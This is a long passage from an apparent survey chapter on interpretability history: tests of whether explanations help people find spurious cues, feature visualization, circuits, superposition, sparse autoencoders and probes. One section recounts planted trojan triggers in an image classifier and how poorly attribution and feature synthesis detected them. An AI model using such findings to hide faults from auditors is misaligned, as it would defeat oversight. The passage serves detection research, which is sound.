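The attention debate exposed the problem that the QK and OV split addresses, but the split seems to have come mostly from elsewhere. Elhage and colleagues presented their work as the language-model counterpart to the Distill Circuits thread, which had reverse engineered image models. They derived the two circuits by rearranging the formula for an attention head, which required no result from the 2019 papers. They said they did not claim all their points were new, and that many appeared explicitly or implicitly in other papers.

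Barez and colleagues describe a similar separation. They place attention visualisation and the dispute over it in NLP, and trace the circuits programme to feature visualisation in computer vision. By their account, researchers often treated the two as separate lines of work until the name "mechanistic interpretability" brought them together.

The BERT studies are more plausible forerunners of mechanistic interpretability. Clark and colleagues had already treated individual heads as units with their own functions and counted heads that attend to the previous token, a type that induction heads depend on. They did not trace how a later head might use the information those heads moved. Removing a component and measuring the effect was also an established NLP method before Olsson and colleagues applied it to induction heads, and Serrano and Smith cite erasure experiments from 2016. These examples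 support a claim of shared methods and some earlier findings, but they do not show that mechanistic interpretability developed directly from this work.

Researchers still use attention maps, now usually to generate hypotheses. In their 2026 review, Sawant and Krejčí credit these maps with revealing heads that track acronyms or associate pronouns with gender stereotypes. They add that a map shows where information may flow, but not always what the information is or whether the prediction depends on it. Answering those questions requires analyzing the OV circuit and using an intervention such as activation patching.

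## Whether explanations helped people find faults in models

Researchers can test explanations by giving them to people doing a task, such as deciding whether a classifier is fit for release. For AI safety, the most relevant task is finding faults. Between 2016 and 2021, several groups reported faults that their explanations had exposed. In controlled experiments from the same years and later, explanations helped much less, especially when people did not know what kind of fault to expect.

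### Snow behind the wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw the same pictures with LIME explanations, only 3 trusted it, and 25 mentioned snow.

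The effect is large, but the fault was easy to find. Nearly half the students had thought of snow before they saw any explanation, and snow is a large, visible part of the picture and easy to name. No comparison group looked at the ten predictions a second time without explanations, so part of the change may come from asking the same people the same questions twice.

The LIME paper also reports two larger experiments with people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Both experiments used the newsgroup classifier that had learned to rely on message headers. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts but 57.3% on a new collection of web pages about Christianity and atheism. A second version, trained after the researchers removed many of the misleading words, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. People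 who saw explanations from both generally picked the better one, even when the explanations came from a simpler method than LIME.

In the other experiment, people with no training in machine learning repaired the worse classifier. Ten of them read explanations and marked words that the classifier should not use, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Other participants repeated this on each new version for two more rounds. The process took under 11 minutes per classifier and removed about 200 words. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although none of the participants had seen them. Participants could make the repair because each input feature was a word, and ordinary knowledge is enough to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion.

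### Horse tags and X-ray markers

Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a fault that nobody had planted in a classifier that recognised horses in a standard collection of photographs. Their LRP heatmaps often highlighted a line of text in the corner of the picture that named the photograph's source, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

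Because a single heatmap could have been an oddity, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a program to group the heatmaps of many pictures by similarity, which showed that the classifier repeatedly relied on the tag. The heatmaps did not establish that the tag caused the prediction, but editing the pictures did. When the tag was removed, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when the tag was pasted onto a picture of a car, it classified the picture as a horse.

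DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, examined models that appeared to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The first sign of a fault was that the models did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. A possible reason was that the positive and negative images in a common training set came from different sources. Saliency maps then highlighted text markers and regions outside the lungs. The team checked these leads by editing images directly and by using a generative network to alter X-rays so that the model would classify them as positive or negative.

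In both cases the heatmaps narrowed the search, and other evidence confirmed the fault. Someone also had to know that the source tag was not part of the horse and that the X-ray marker was not a sign of disease. Published discoveries do not show how many faults the same heatmaps missed, so researchers have to plant faults themselves to measure that.

### Planted backgrounds

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs, using images in which they had placed every bird against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it classified empty skies and forests with 97% accuracy. On the whole, maps from the 15 attribution methods tested did mark the background. The team compared them with an ideal map that marked only the background, and 13 of the methods scored between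 0.44 and 0.70 on structural similarity (SSIM), while two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. Scores were higher, from 0.78 to 0.98, against a second reference map, but the team had weighted that map by each method's own output for the background alone, which makes agreement easier.

People made only limited use of attribution maps when judging models. In one study, 54 participants acted as quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw pictures, predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend each model for sale. For a sound model, the median ratings were 4 with the gradient, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For a model that relied on backgrounds, they were 2, 2 and 3, respectively. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight the part they expected, but some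 still recommended the model.

Participants rejected other faulty models more firmly, including one trained on wrong labels and one whose top layer had random weights, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong, which they could see without a map. Adebayo and colleagues note that this may be specific to dog breeds, and that people might rely less on the predictions in a field they know nothing about. But they would also find it harder in such a field to judge whether a map highlights the right thing.

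The maps were of little use for finding wrong training labels. The map for a mislabelled picture looked much like the map for the same picture from a model trained with the correct label, with structural similarity (SSIM) scores from 0.73 to 0.99.

### Cues that nobody mentioned

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user, unlike the researchers in the bird-and-dog experiment, doesn't know where to look. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. They counted a model as faulty only if adding this cue to a new picture moved the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time. In a sound model this happened less than 10% of the time for every cue.

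These are the SSIM scores for the hospital tag on hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagged X-ray, faulty model: map compared with the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tagged X-ray, sound model: map compared with the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Untagged X-ray: faulty model's map compared with sound model's | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

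The maps from all four methods marked the tag when the model relied on it (first row), but they also marked it when the model ignored it (second row), so the first row alone could mislead. For dog photographs, the plain gradient even scored higher for the sound model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). Guided backpropagation scored highest in both rows. That fits its earlier failure in randomization tests, since a method that reproduces visible structure will mark a conspicuous tag in either model. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

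The third row represents a user who has only untagged pictures. Adebayo and colleagues read it as evidence that the methods do not reveal an unknown cue, but the scores for three of the methods are less clear. By the team's own rule of thumb, a score between 0.2 and 0.4 means weak similarity, so the maps of the two models did differ. But a user normally has only one model and no sound copy to compare it with. Even with one, the user would need to know how much the maps of two sound models differ.

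*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) defends some explanation methods as ways to detect unknown cues. It proposes a score for how well a method can do this, designed to be comparable across all types of explanation. A high score would mean that the explanations contain usable information, but a person looking at a few heatmaps might still miss it.

The 2022 study therefore also tested people. About half of its 200 participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible spurious cues and told the other group nothing. Participants saw predictions alone or together with one of three explanations: SmoothGrad maps, a ranking of the most influential training examples, or scores from TCAV, a method that measures how much a class depends on a concept the user has specified. They again rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model. The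 medians were:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, every explanation lowered the rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, but 3 is the midpoint of the scale, and the influential examples lowered the rating of the sound model just as much. Only people who had both the warning and the TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. TCAV can test for a hospital tag only if someone has already defined it as a concept, so this success also depended on someone already suspecting the tag.

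### Why an unsuspected fault is harder to find

To check whether a model relies on a suspected cue, a user can pick an image that contains the cue, compute the saliency map for the class associated with it, and see whether the map highlights the cue. Adebayo and colleagues recommend essentially this procedure to practitioners. A user who does not suspect a particular cue does not know which image, class or part of the map to check.

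A feature attribution scores only what is present in the input, so the map of an untagged X-ray cannot highlight a tag. If a cue appears in a share p of the images, and the user looks at n maps chosen at random, the probability that at least one of them contains the cue is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The source tag appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures, so a user who looked at ten maps would have an 89% chance of seeing it. If a cue appeared in one image out of 3,000, that chance would fall to 0.3%, and the user would need about 2,100 maps for an even chance. If the cue appears only after release, maps of existing data can't reveal it.

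Even when a saliency map highlights a spurious cue, the user has to recognise it as a fault. A highlighted patch on a bone may mark disease or an artefact of the imaging machine. Models without faults also produce highlights in odd places, so each suspicious patch needs a separate test, such as editing the image. Other cues are not confined to a patch. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner, which may affect the whole image.

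To be useful for safety, an understanding of a model must reveal faults nobody was looking for, and these obstacles make that harder. The wolf, horse and X-ray cases met this requirement only in part, because the cue in each was common, visible and easy to name.

### Hidden triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an ImageNet classifier. A trojan is a fault that makes a model give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appears, and these triggers were absent from ordinary test data. They planted the trojans by altering a small share of the training images, in most cases one in 3,000 per trojan. A smiley-face patch made the classifier answer "bullfrog", a jellybean texture made it label piggy banks as rulers, and a fork anywhere in a photograph could make it answer "cicada". The patches and textures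 worked on 82% to 100% of validation images, and natural objects such as the fork worked on 31% to 43%. Accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

The team first tested attribution methods on images that contained the trigger patch, an advantage the methods would not have in practice. They ran 16 methods on two networks and measured how well each map matched the patch's true location. Most did little or no better than a simple edge detector. A user with such an image might do as well by looking at the image and the wrong prediction.

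Casper and colleagues then tried feature synthesis, which needs no image containing the trigger. A program starts from an arbitrary pattern and repeatedly adjusts it to make the model give the target answer more strongly, in the hope that the result will resemble the trigger. They tested seven existing methods and two of their own. For each method, 100 people looked at the synthesised pictures and chose the trigger from eight options. Another 100 saw the pictures from all nine methods together, for a total of 1,000 participants.

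Guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. The best single methods did clearly better, but none reached 50% on average. No method worked for the trojans based on textures. The combined pictures gave the best overall result, but the margin was not statistically significant.

These participants knew that a trigger existed and were given a list that included it, so a real investigator would have a harder task. Casper and colleagues add that models tend to learn trojans unusually strongly, so ordinary faults may be harder to find. They also warn that failing on 12 trojans in one survey format is not enough reason to dismiss a method.

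Casper and colleagues picked the ten neurons in the second-to-last layer that most increased the network's output for the target class and synthesised a picture for each. People learned less from these pictures than from one made for the output neuron alone, probably because several neurons together recognise the trigger and many of them also respond to unrelated things. The most successful methods came from research on adversarial attacks rather than on explanation.

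### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, also tested a more general kind of understanding, whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. Trained students studied examples of a model's behaviour and then predicted its outputs on new inputs, or on altered versions of inputs they had seen. The models classified short texts and tables of personal data. Of five explanation methods, LIME clearly helped with the tables, and a method that compares the input with typical cases helped with the altered inputs. The study found no clear evidence of a benefit for the other combinations. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones had helped them, so asking users whether an explanation is useful is a poor substitute for testing whether it helps them.

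*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin et al., 2022) reports a similar test on image classifiers with 1,150 participants. Attribution maps helped people predict the outputs of a classifier that relied on the background to separate huskies from wolves. They also helped with a classifier of leaves, which most participants knew little about, but not with a standard ImageNet task. Common faithfulness scores poorly predicted which maps would be useful.

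*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) showed that even faithful explanations can make people worse at catching a model's mistakes. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model's coefficients, which describe exactly how it works, and others saw only its predictions. Across several experiments with 3,800 people in total, those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output. But people who saw coefficients were worse at noticing and correcting a large mistake on an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much information to attend to. This is a problem for Rudin's proposal to replace explained black boxes with readable models, at least where a person is meant to catch errors.

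Adebayo and colleagues report that, in a large study of image tasks by Nguyen and colleagues, attribution maps helped users no more than seeing the most similar training images did. The 2020 debugging paper describes a study by Alqaraawi and colleagues in which LRP maps improved people's understanding of a classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images.

Most of these experiments gave participants a short time with an unfamiliar model, whereas an engineer may spend months on one. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that current evaluations might not transfer to real use, and proposes a shared collection of misleading datasets and faulty models for testing.

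### What researchers publish and what users report

Five years later, user studies were still rare in machine-learning research on explanation. In *Position*, a 2026 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues analysed 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences, ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, mostly from 2023 and 2024. By their count, 11% included a user study, 77% proposed a new method, 11% formally defined their goal and 56% claimed to test faithfulness. Feature attribution, at 18%, was no longer the leading topic. Concept-based explanations, which here include sparse autoencoders, made up 31%, and mechanistic interpretability 19%, with some overlap.

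The survey used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88%, but with so small a sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Overall agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy for the rarest categories. If 11% of papers have a user study, always answering "no" to that question would be right 89% of the time. The survey also left out the human-computer interaction venues where user studies are more common. Its shares for user studies are best read as rough figures for machine-learning conferences only.

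Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc explanations in a recent project. Feature attribution was the most common choice, used by 24 respondents (70.6%), who together named 16 techniques. Of all respondents, 52.9% said they chose a method for its ease of use or good documentation, 47.1% cited popularity, and only 29.4% cited rigorous research.

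In the same survey, 15 people (44.1%) did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same number said that explanations had helped them significantly. The published totals do not show how far these two groups overlap. Another 32.4% said explanations had helped moderately, and one person said they had not helped at all. Nearly a quarter either had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct or had assumed they were because they matched expectations. Comparing an explanation with expectations tests its plausibility and would tend to miss a fault nobody suspected.

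The survey had only 34 respondents, too few for precise percentages, and 70.6% of them worked in universities, so it is a poor guide to industry. People who found explanations useful may also have been more willing to answer. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite earlier evidence that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand. The positive answers still deserve some weight. Respondents used explanations to understand data (58.8%) and for debugging (52.9%), and someone who fixes a model after looking at a heatmap has benefited even if nobody formally checked the heatmap.

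Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude from these results that the field should prioritize definitions, required properties, evaluation and practical use over new methods. They do not ask for a halt to methods research, and they exempt work on model internals whose main aim is scientific understanding. They consider the objection that deep learning advanced by trial and error before it had a theory, and answer that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, predictive performance, which explanation research lacks. Planted-fault tests could supply part of such a measure, since the researcher knows the right answer, but only for the kinds of fault that someone has thought to plant.

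In their 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez and colleagues judge attribution helpful for triage, debugging and initial auditing in safety work, but insufficient on its own when someone needs an explanation of internal computation. They cover attribution only briefly, and they base this judgement on its known unreliability and on what it leaves out, not on user studies. The fault-finding experiments support the claim that attribution is insufficient more strongly than the claim that it is helpful. Attribution has helped with debugging mainly where the cue was visible, someone could recognise it as irrelevant, and a further test could confirm it. An auditor who has to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability has no such cue to check, and Barez and colleagues list that task among those that call for mechanistic analysis.

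## From feature visualization to circuits

Feature visualization generates an image that strongly activates a chosen part of a network, showing what that part responds to. It uses the same derivatives as a saliency map but doesn't need a photograph. Barez and colleagues count it among the foundations of the circuits programme, and the circuit researchers' citations support this.

### Climbing the gradient of an activation

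Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, wanted a way to compare what different deep networks had learned. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) credits them with posing the problem of activation maximization:

x* = arg max_x a_i(x),

where a_i(x) is the activation of unit i for the image x. A program starts from some image, such as random noise, and repeatedly takes a small step that raises the activation:

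x ← x + η · ∂a_i/∂x,

where η is the step size. Training a network changes the weights to suit the images, while this procedure keeps the weights fixed and changes the image.

The bare objective may have no solution. If a unit simply computes w · x, its gradient is w everywhere, so the program can go on brightening the same pattern forever. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, therefore subtracted a penalty for large pixel values:

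arg max_I S_c(I) − λ‖I‖².

For a linear score w · I with penalty λ‖I‖², the optimal image is w/(2λ), which is a picture of the weights. A deep network has no such formula, and optimisation finds only a local optimum. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class score rather than the softmax probability, because optimisation can raise the probability of "goose" just by lowering the scores of the other classes.

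Their gradient saliency map comes from the same paper. It takes the derivative of the class score once, at a real photograph, whereas feature visualization takes the derivative repeatedly and adjusts the image each time.

### Looking at the middle layers

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, objected that Erhan's method needed a carefully chosen starting image and did not show how much variation a unit tolerates. They instead started from real images, finding the nine validation images that activated each filter most strongly. They then set all other activations in the layer to zero and sent the remaining signal back to the pixels through a network that reversed each operation in turn.

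The resulting pictures showed corners and edges in layer 2, textures in layer 3, dog faces and birds' legs in layer 4, and whole objects in layer 5. The nine image patches for one filter in layer 5 seemed to have nothing in common, but the projections showed that the filter responded to the grass in the background.

These projections look convincing partly because the method reuses information from the original image. To reverse a pooling step, which keeps only the largest activation in each small region, it uses a record of where those activations were in that image. As Zeiler and Fergus noted, the projection therefore resembles a piece of the original image. They got better evidence by covering parts of an image with a grey square. In their examples, the filter's activity dropped sharply when the square hid the structure shown in the projection.

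Zeiler and Fergus also used their visualizations to improve the leading ImageNet classifier, whose early layers covered medium-sized patterns poorly and contained artefacts. They reduced the first filters from 11 × 11 pixels to 7 × 7 and moved them across the image in steps of 2 pixels instead of 4, and the classifier became more accurate. This was a modest example of an explanation guiding a repair, although the repair changed the architecture and required training a new network.

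### Why the images need constraints

A penalty on pixel values does not make the generated images recognisable. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) reported that unconstrained optimization produces noise and fine repeating patterns that activate the unit strongly but never occur in photographs. They did not fully understand why, but pooling and filters that skip pixels contribute by creating checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

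Researchers had already tried many remedies. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several because earlier images were hard to recognise. Some methods blur the image between steps or penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses noise but also genuine edges. Others shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes keep growing. The most photorealistic results come from using a second model that has learned what natural images look like, but then it may be unclear which model a detail comes from. The conflict between faithfulness and plausibility recurs here, since the constraints that make a picture easier to recognise can also add things the unit does not detect.

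Even a clear optimized image may show only part of what a unit responds to. One unit's image appeared to show the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimized several images together to activate the unit and to differ from one another. Some of the new images had no eyes, so the unit seemed to respond mostly to fur. The photographs that activated it were consistent with this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

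### Attribution between hidden layers

A picture of what a unit detects leaves open what the network does with it. Google Research's announcement of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* named this as the gap in the 2017 work. In the article itself, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) filled the gap with attribution. They scored hidden unit k for class c as

a_k · ∂S_c/∂a_k,

which is gradient times input with an activation in place of a pixel. They labelled each unit with its feature visualization, so a user looking at a photograph of a Labrador could see how much a floppy-ear detector contributed to the prediction. They considered single pixels a poor unit of explanation, because the meaning of a pixel depends so heavily on the pixels around it. The same calculation also gave scores from one hidden layer to another.

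*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledged recent evidence that many attribution methods were unreliable, but defended attribution between adjacent layers. Before the ReLU, a unit j in the next layer computes

z_j = Σ_i w_ij a_i + b_j,

so the contribution of unit i is exactly w_ij a_i. The inputs do not interact in this sum, and it was interaction that gave AND and OR the same Shapley values. For layers further apart, the article offered only its writers' experience that scores for high-level features were more consistent than scores for pixels.

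Circuit analysis studies the weight w_ij, which is the same for every image, unlike the contribution w_ij a_i. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) compares this task to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, with the weights as its instructions.

### A car detector and its weights

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out the circuits programme using InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier. They made three claims, which they called speculative. The first was that networks consist of understandable features, which correspond to directions in a layer's activations. The second was that weights connect these features into circuits, which people can also understand. The third was that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim, mostly from simple detectors that appeared in several architectures.

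One of their circuits detects cars. It can be read in three steps.

1. An earlier layer contains units that respond to windows, to car bodies and to wheels. The researchers identified what such units detect from feature visualizations and from photographs that activate them.
2. A small grid of weights connects each of these units to the car detector, with one weight for each relative position. A positive weight means that finding the part in that position excites the detector, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it.
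3. The weights from the window unit are positive at the top of the grid, and those from the wheel unit are positive at the bottom. The detector therefore looks for windows above wheels.

As a simplified example, suppose each part adds 1 to the car detector's input in its expected position and subtracts 1 in the opposite position. An upright car gives 1 + 1 = 2, while an upside-down car gives −1 − 1 = −2, which the ReLU turns into 0.

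A heatmap for an ordinary photograph of a car might highlight the windows and wheels whether the detector requires windows above wheels or accepts them in any arrangement, so a researcher could not use it to tell the two detectors apart. The detectors' weights differ, and the researcher can use them to predict how each will respond to an upside-down car without needing a photograph of one.

Weights also distinguish the functions that SHAP could not. For inputs of 0 or 1, a network can compute AND and OR as

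AND = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), OR = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂).

The two formulas have weights and biases with different signs. Olah and colleagues reported finding circuits in InceptionV1 that compute AND, OR and XOR on visual features. So for small circuits, this kind of analysis can tell apart models that behave alike but compute differently.

Reading the weights works only if the researcher has understood the units correctly. In his slides for a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, and said that nobody fully understood any non-trivial network. The weights into a unit also don't show how much the final prediction depends on that unit. To test this dependence in a different circuit, the team removed a detector for heads and necks facing right, and the slides report that the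 network then misclassified animals facing right.

His team also rebuilt a circuit from their explanation of it. Using a short program, they hand-set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers to match their account of how the network detects curves. The artificial curve detectors behaved much like the original ones. The test is demanding because a wrong account would be unlikely to produce a working detector. A saliency map contains far too little information for anyone to attempt such a test.

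### How far to trust the pictures

The circuit researchers used feature visualizations almost as names for neurons, so errors in the pictures could carry over into their descriptions of circuits. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski et al., 2020) tested whether the pictures help people predict which images will activate a unit. Participants were right 82% of the time with feature visualizations and 92% with natural images that strongly activate the same unit, compared with 50% for guessing. When they saw only one example, the figures were 65% and 73%. They were also faster and more confident with natural images. Natural images were more informative in most layers, for both experts and lay people, and for both randomly chosen and hand-picked units.

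Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues raised a more fundamental doubt about feature visualization in *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023). They built networks whose feature visualizations showed arbitrary pictures unrelated to how the units responded to natural images. They also found that ordinary networks process feature visualizations very differently from natural images. They proved that feature visualization can reliably explain only a very small class of functions, which does not include neural networks in general. Co-author Blair Bilodeau also led the work on impossibility theorems for attribution.

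*Feature Visualization* had already argued that synthetic images are preferable for some purposes because they separate what causes an activation from what merely accompanies the cause. If every photograph of a wheel also contains a road, natural examples cannot show which of the two a unit detects. An optimized image contains only what raised the activation, apart from the effects of the constraints on the optimization. Borowski and colleagues tested prediction on ordinary photographs, where knowing what usually accompanies the cause is just as useful. However, the result from Geirhos and colleagues limits this argument for synthetic images. If synthetic images activate a unit by a different route from photographs, they show a real cause of its activity, but not necessarily the one that matters in normal use.

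A better reply is to use several kinds of evidence. For curve detectors, *Zoom In* combines optimized images with six other tests:

- checking which photographs activate the unit strongly and which only moderately;
- drawing artificial curves with controlled angles and curvature;
- rotating photographs to see whether the detector for the next angle takes over;
- reading the weights into the unit;
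- checking whether later units use it as a curve detector;
- rebuilding it by hand.

A unit manipulated to produce a misleading picture would probably fail some of these tests, and the mechanism added to do this would have to appear in the weights. But Olah and colleagues conceded that they did not understand many of the smaller weights into curve detectors and could not rule out rare cases in which something else activated them. Several of the tests also take a lot of work for units that detect complicated things. Both replies were published before the criticisms, so neither addresses the later experiments.

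### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its feature visualizations show whiskers, fur and shiny metal separately, so the neuron isn't detecting a subtle property that cats and cars share. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and considered them a major obstacle to understanding circuits, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections.

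The car circuit suggests how this happens. The network has a neuron that detects only cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect other things, especially dogs. *Zoom In* called this spreading "superposition" and proposed that it saves neurons. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still detect which one is present.

Two neurons are enough to store three features in this way. Give the features the directions

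d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2),

which point 120 degrees apart. To read feature k, a later layer computes ReLU(d_k · x). If only feature 2 is active, x = d₂, and the three products are −½, 1 and −½. The ReLU removes the negative values and leaves the correct answer. If features 1 and 2 are active together, each is read at only half its strength, so the arrangement works well only when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. In higher dimensions the saving is much greater, because the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

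The problem was worse in language models. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic with Olah and others, writes that the company's researchers found some neurons with clear meanings, but that the vast majority mixed many unrelated words and concepts. By his account, this blocked progress until they and others found that sparse autoencoders could recover cleaner concepts from combinations of neurons.

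### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large set of directions and rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few of them. In its basic form it computes

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e), x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

Each entry of f measures how active one feature is, and the matching column of W_d is that feature's direction. There are usually many more entries in f than neurons in x. Training minimises

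L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_k f_k.

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing x. The second penalises the total activity of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Training usually also fixes the length of the columns of W_d, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the columns to compensate.

The three directions above show why the penalty is necessary. They add up to zero, so d₂ equals d₁ + 2d₂ + d₃. Both versions reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the penalty is λ for feature 2 alone and 4λ for the combination of all three. The penalty therefore selects the simpler description, but it does not guarantee that this description matches the features the network uses. Later tests of SAEs investigated that question.

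SAEs did not come from explainable AI. Amodei called them an existing technique from signal processing, and Barez and colleagues trace them to decades of work on sparse coding, including a 1996 study by Bruno Olshausen and David Field. Olshausen and Field studied vision and wanted to know why cells in the visual cortex respond to short edges at particular angles. They looked for a set of small patterns φ_k from which a program could rebuild patches of natural photographs, using only a few patterns for each patch. In simplified form, they minimised

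‖I − Σ_k a_k φ_k‖² + λ Σ_k S(a_k),

where I is a patch, a_k is the amount of pattern k and S is a penalty that favours values near zero. The patterns that emerged resembled the edges to which the cells respond.

The two objectives are nearly the same. The main differences are that Olshausen and Field decomposed photographs rather than network activations, and searched for the best coefficients for every patch, whereas an SAE calculates them in one step. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had also regrouped activations, using an older technique called non-negative matrix factorization. But it used fewer groups than there were neurons, to keep the display manageable, and computed new groups for each image. An SAE learns more features than there are neurons and uses the same set for every input.

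By mid-2024, researchers had applied SAEs to models with billions of parameters. Amodei reported more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, and estimated that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

### What the circuit researchers credited

The papers on feature visualization credit earlier work at every step. Simonyan and colleagues wrote that they were applying Erhan's method and believed they were the first to use it on ImageNet classifiers. *Feature Visualization* lists Erhan's 2009 report as the source of the core idea and thanks Andrea Vedaldi, who co-wrote the 2013 saliency paper, for his support. *Zoom In* cites Erhan, Simonyan, and Zeiler and Fergus. *Curve Detectors*, a later article in the same series, notes hints of curve-detecting neurons in the figures that Zeiler and Fergus published in 2013.

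*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* also draws on attribution research. It cites integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and the early criticism of saliency methods, and applies a saliency formula to hidden units. Its acknowledgements thank several people, including Amodei, for conversations about interpretability and safety.

Much of this earlier work was academic, but little of it aimed to explain individual decisions to the people they affected. Erhan and colleagues wanted to compare architectures, and Zeiler and Fergus wanted to understand why convolutional networks performed so well and how to improve them. Simonyan and colleagues connected this research to saliency maps. After 2015, some of the main contributions came from researchers at Google. Olah published his in *Distill*, a journal he founded because, according to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, ordinary machine-learning venues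 gave little credit for such work.

Circuit analysis broke more deliberately with other interpretability research in its goal. In his slides, Olah asks whether people can reverse engineer neural networks, and adds that this "generally isn't what interpretability research aims to do". *Zoom In* proposes judging claims about circuits as natural scientists judge claims about organisms, by whether evidence could prove them false, rather than by benchmarks or user studies. It takes several of its tests from visual neuroscience, including the use of controlled artificial stimuli, and thanks neuroscientists for their advice on method. The people it thanks include Bruno Olshausen, which shows that the circuit researchers were in contact with him by 2020, but not that he suggested using sparse coding to separate features in superposition.

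## From linear probes and concept vectors to monitoring language models

Probing tests whether a model's activations encode a chosen property, such as whether a word is a noun, whereas feature visualization searches for images that activate a chosen unit. Researchers first used probes to study what networks learn, and AI companies now run them on live traffic to detect misuse.

### Training and reading a linear probe

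Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a linear classifier to every layer of an image classifier. If h_k is the activation vector of layer k, the probe computes

softmax(W h_k + b).

Training a linear probe adjusts only its weights W and bias b, not the network, so the probe doesn't change what it measures. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers.

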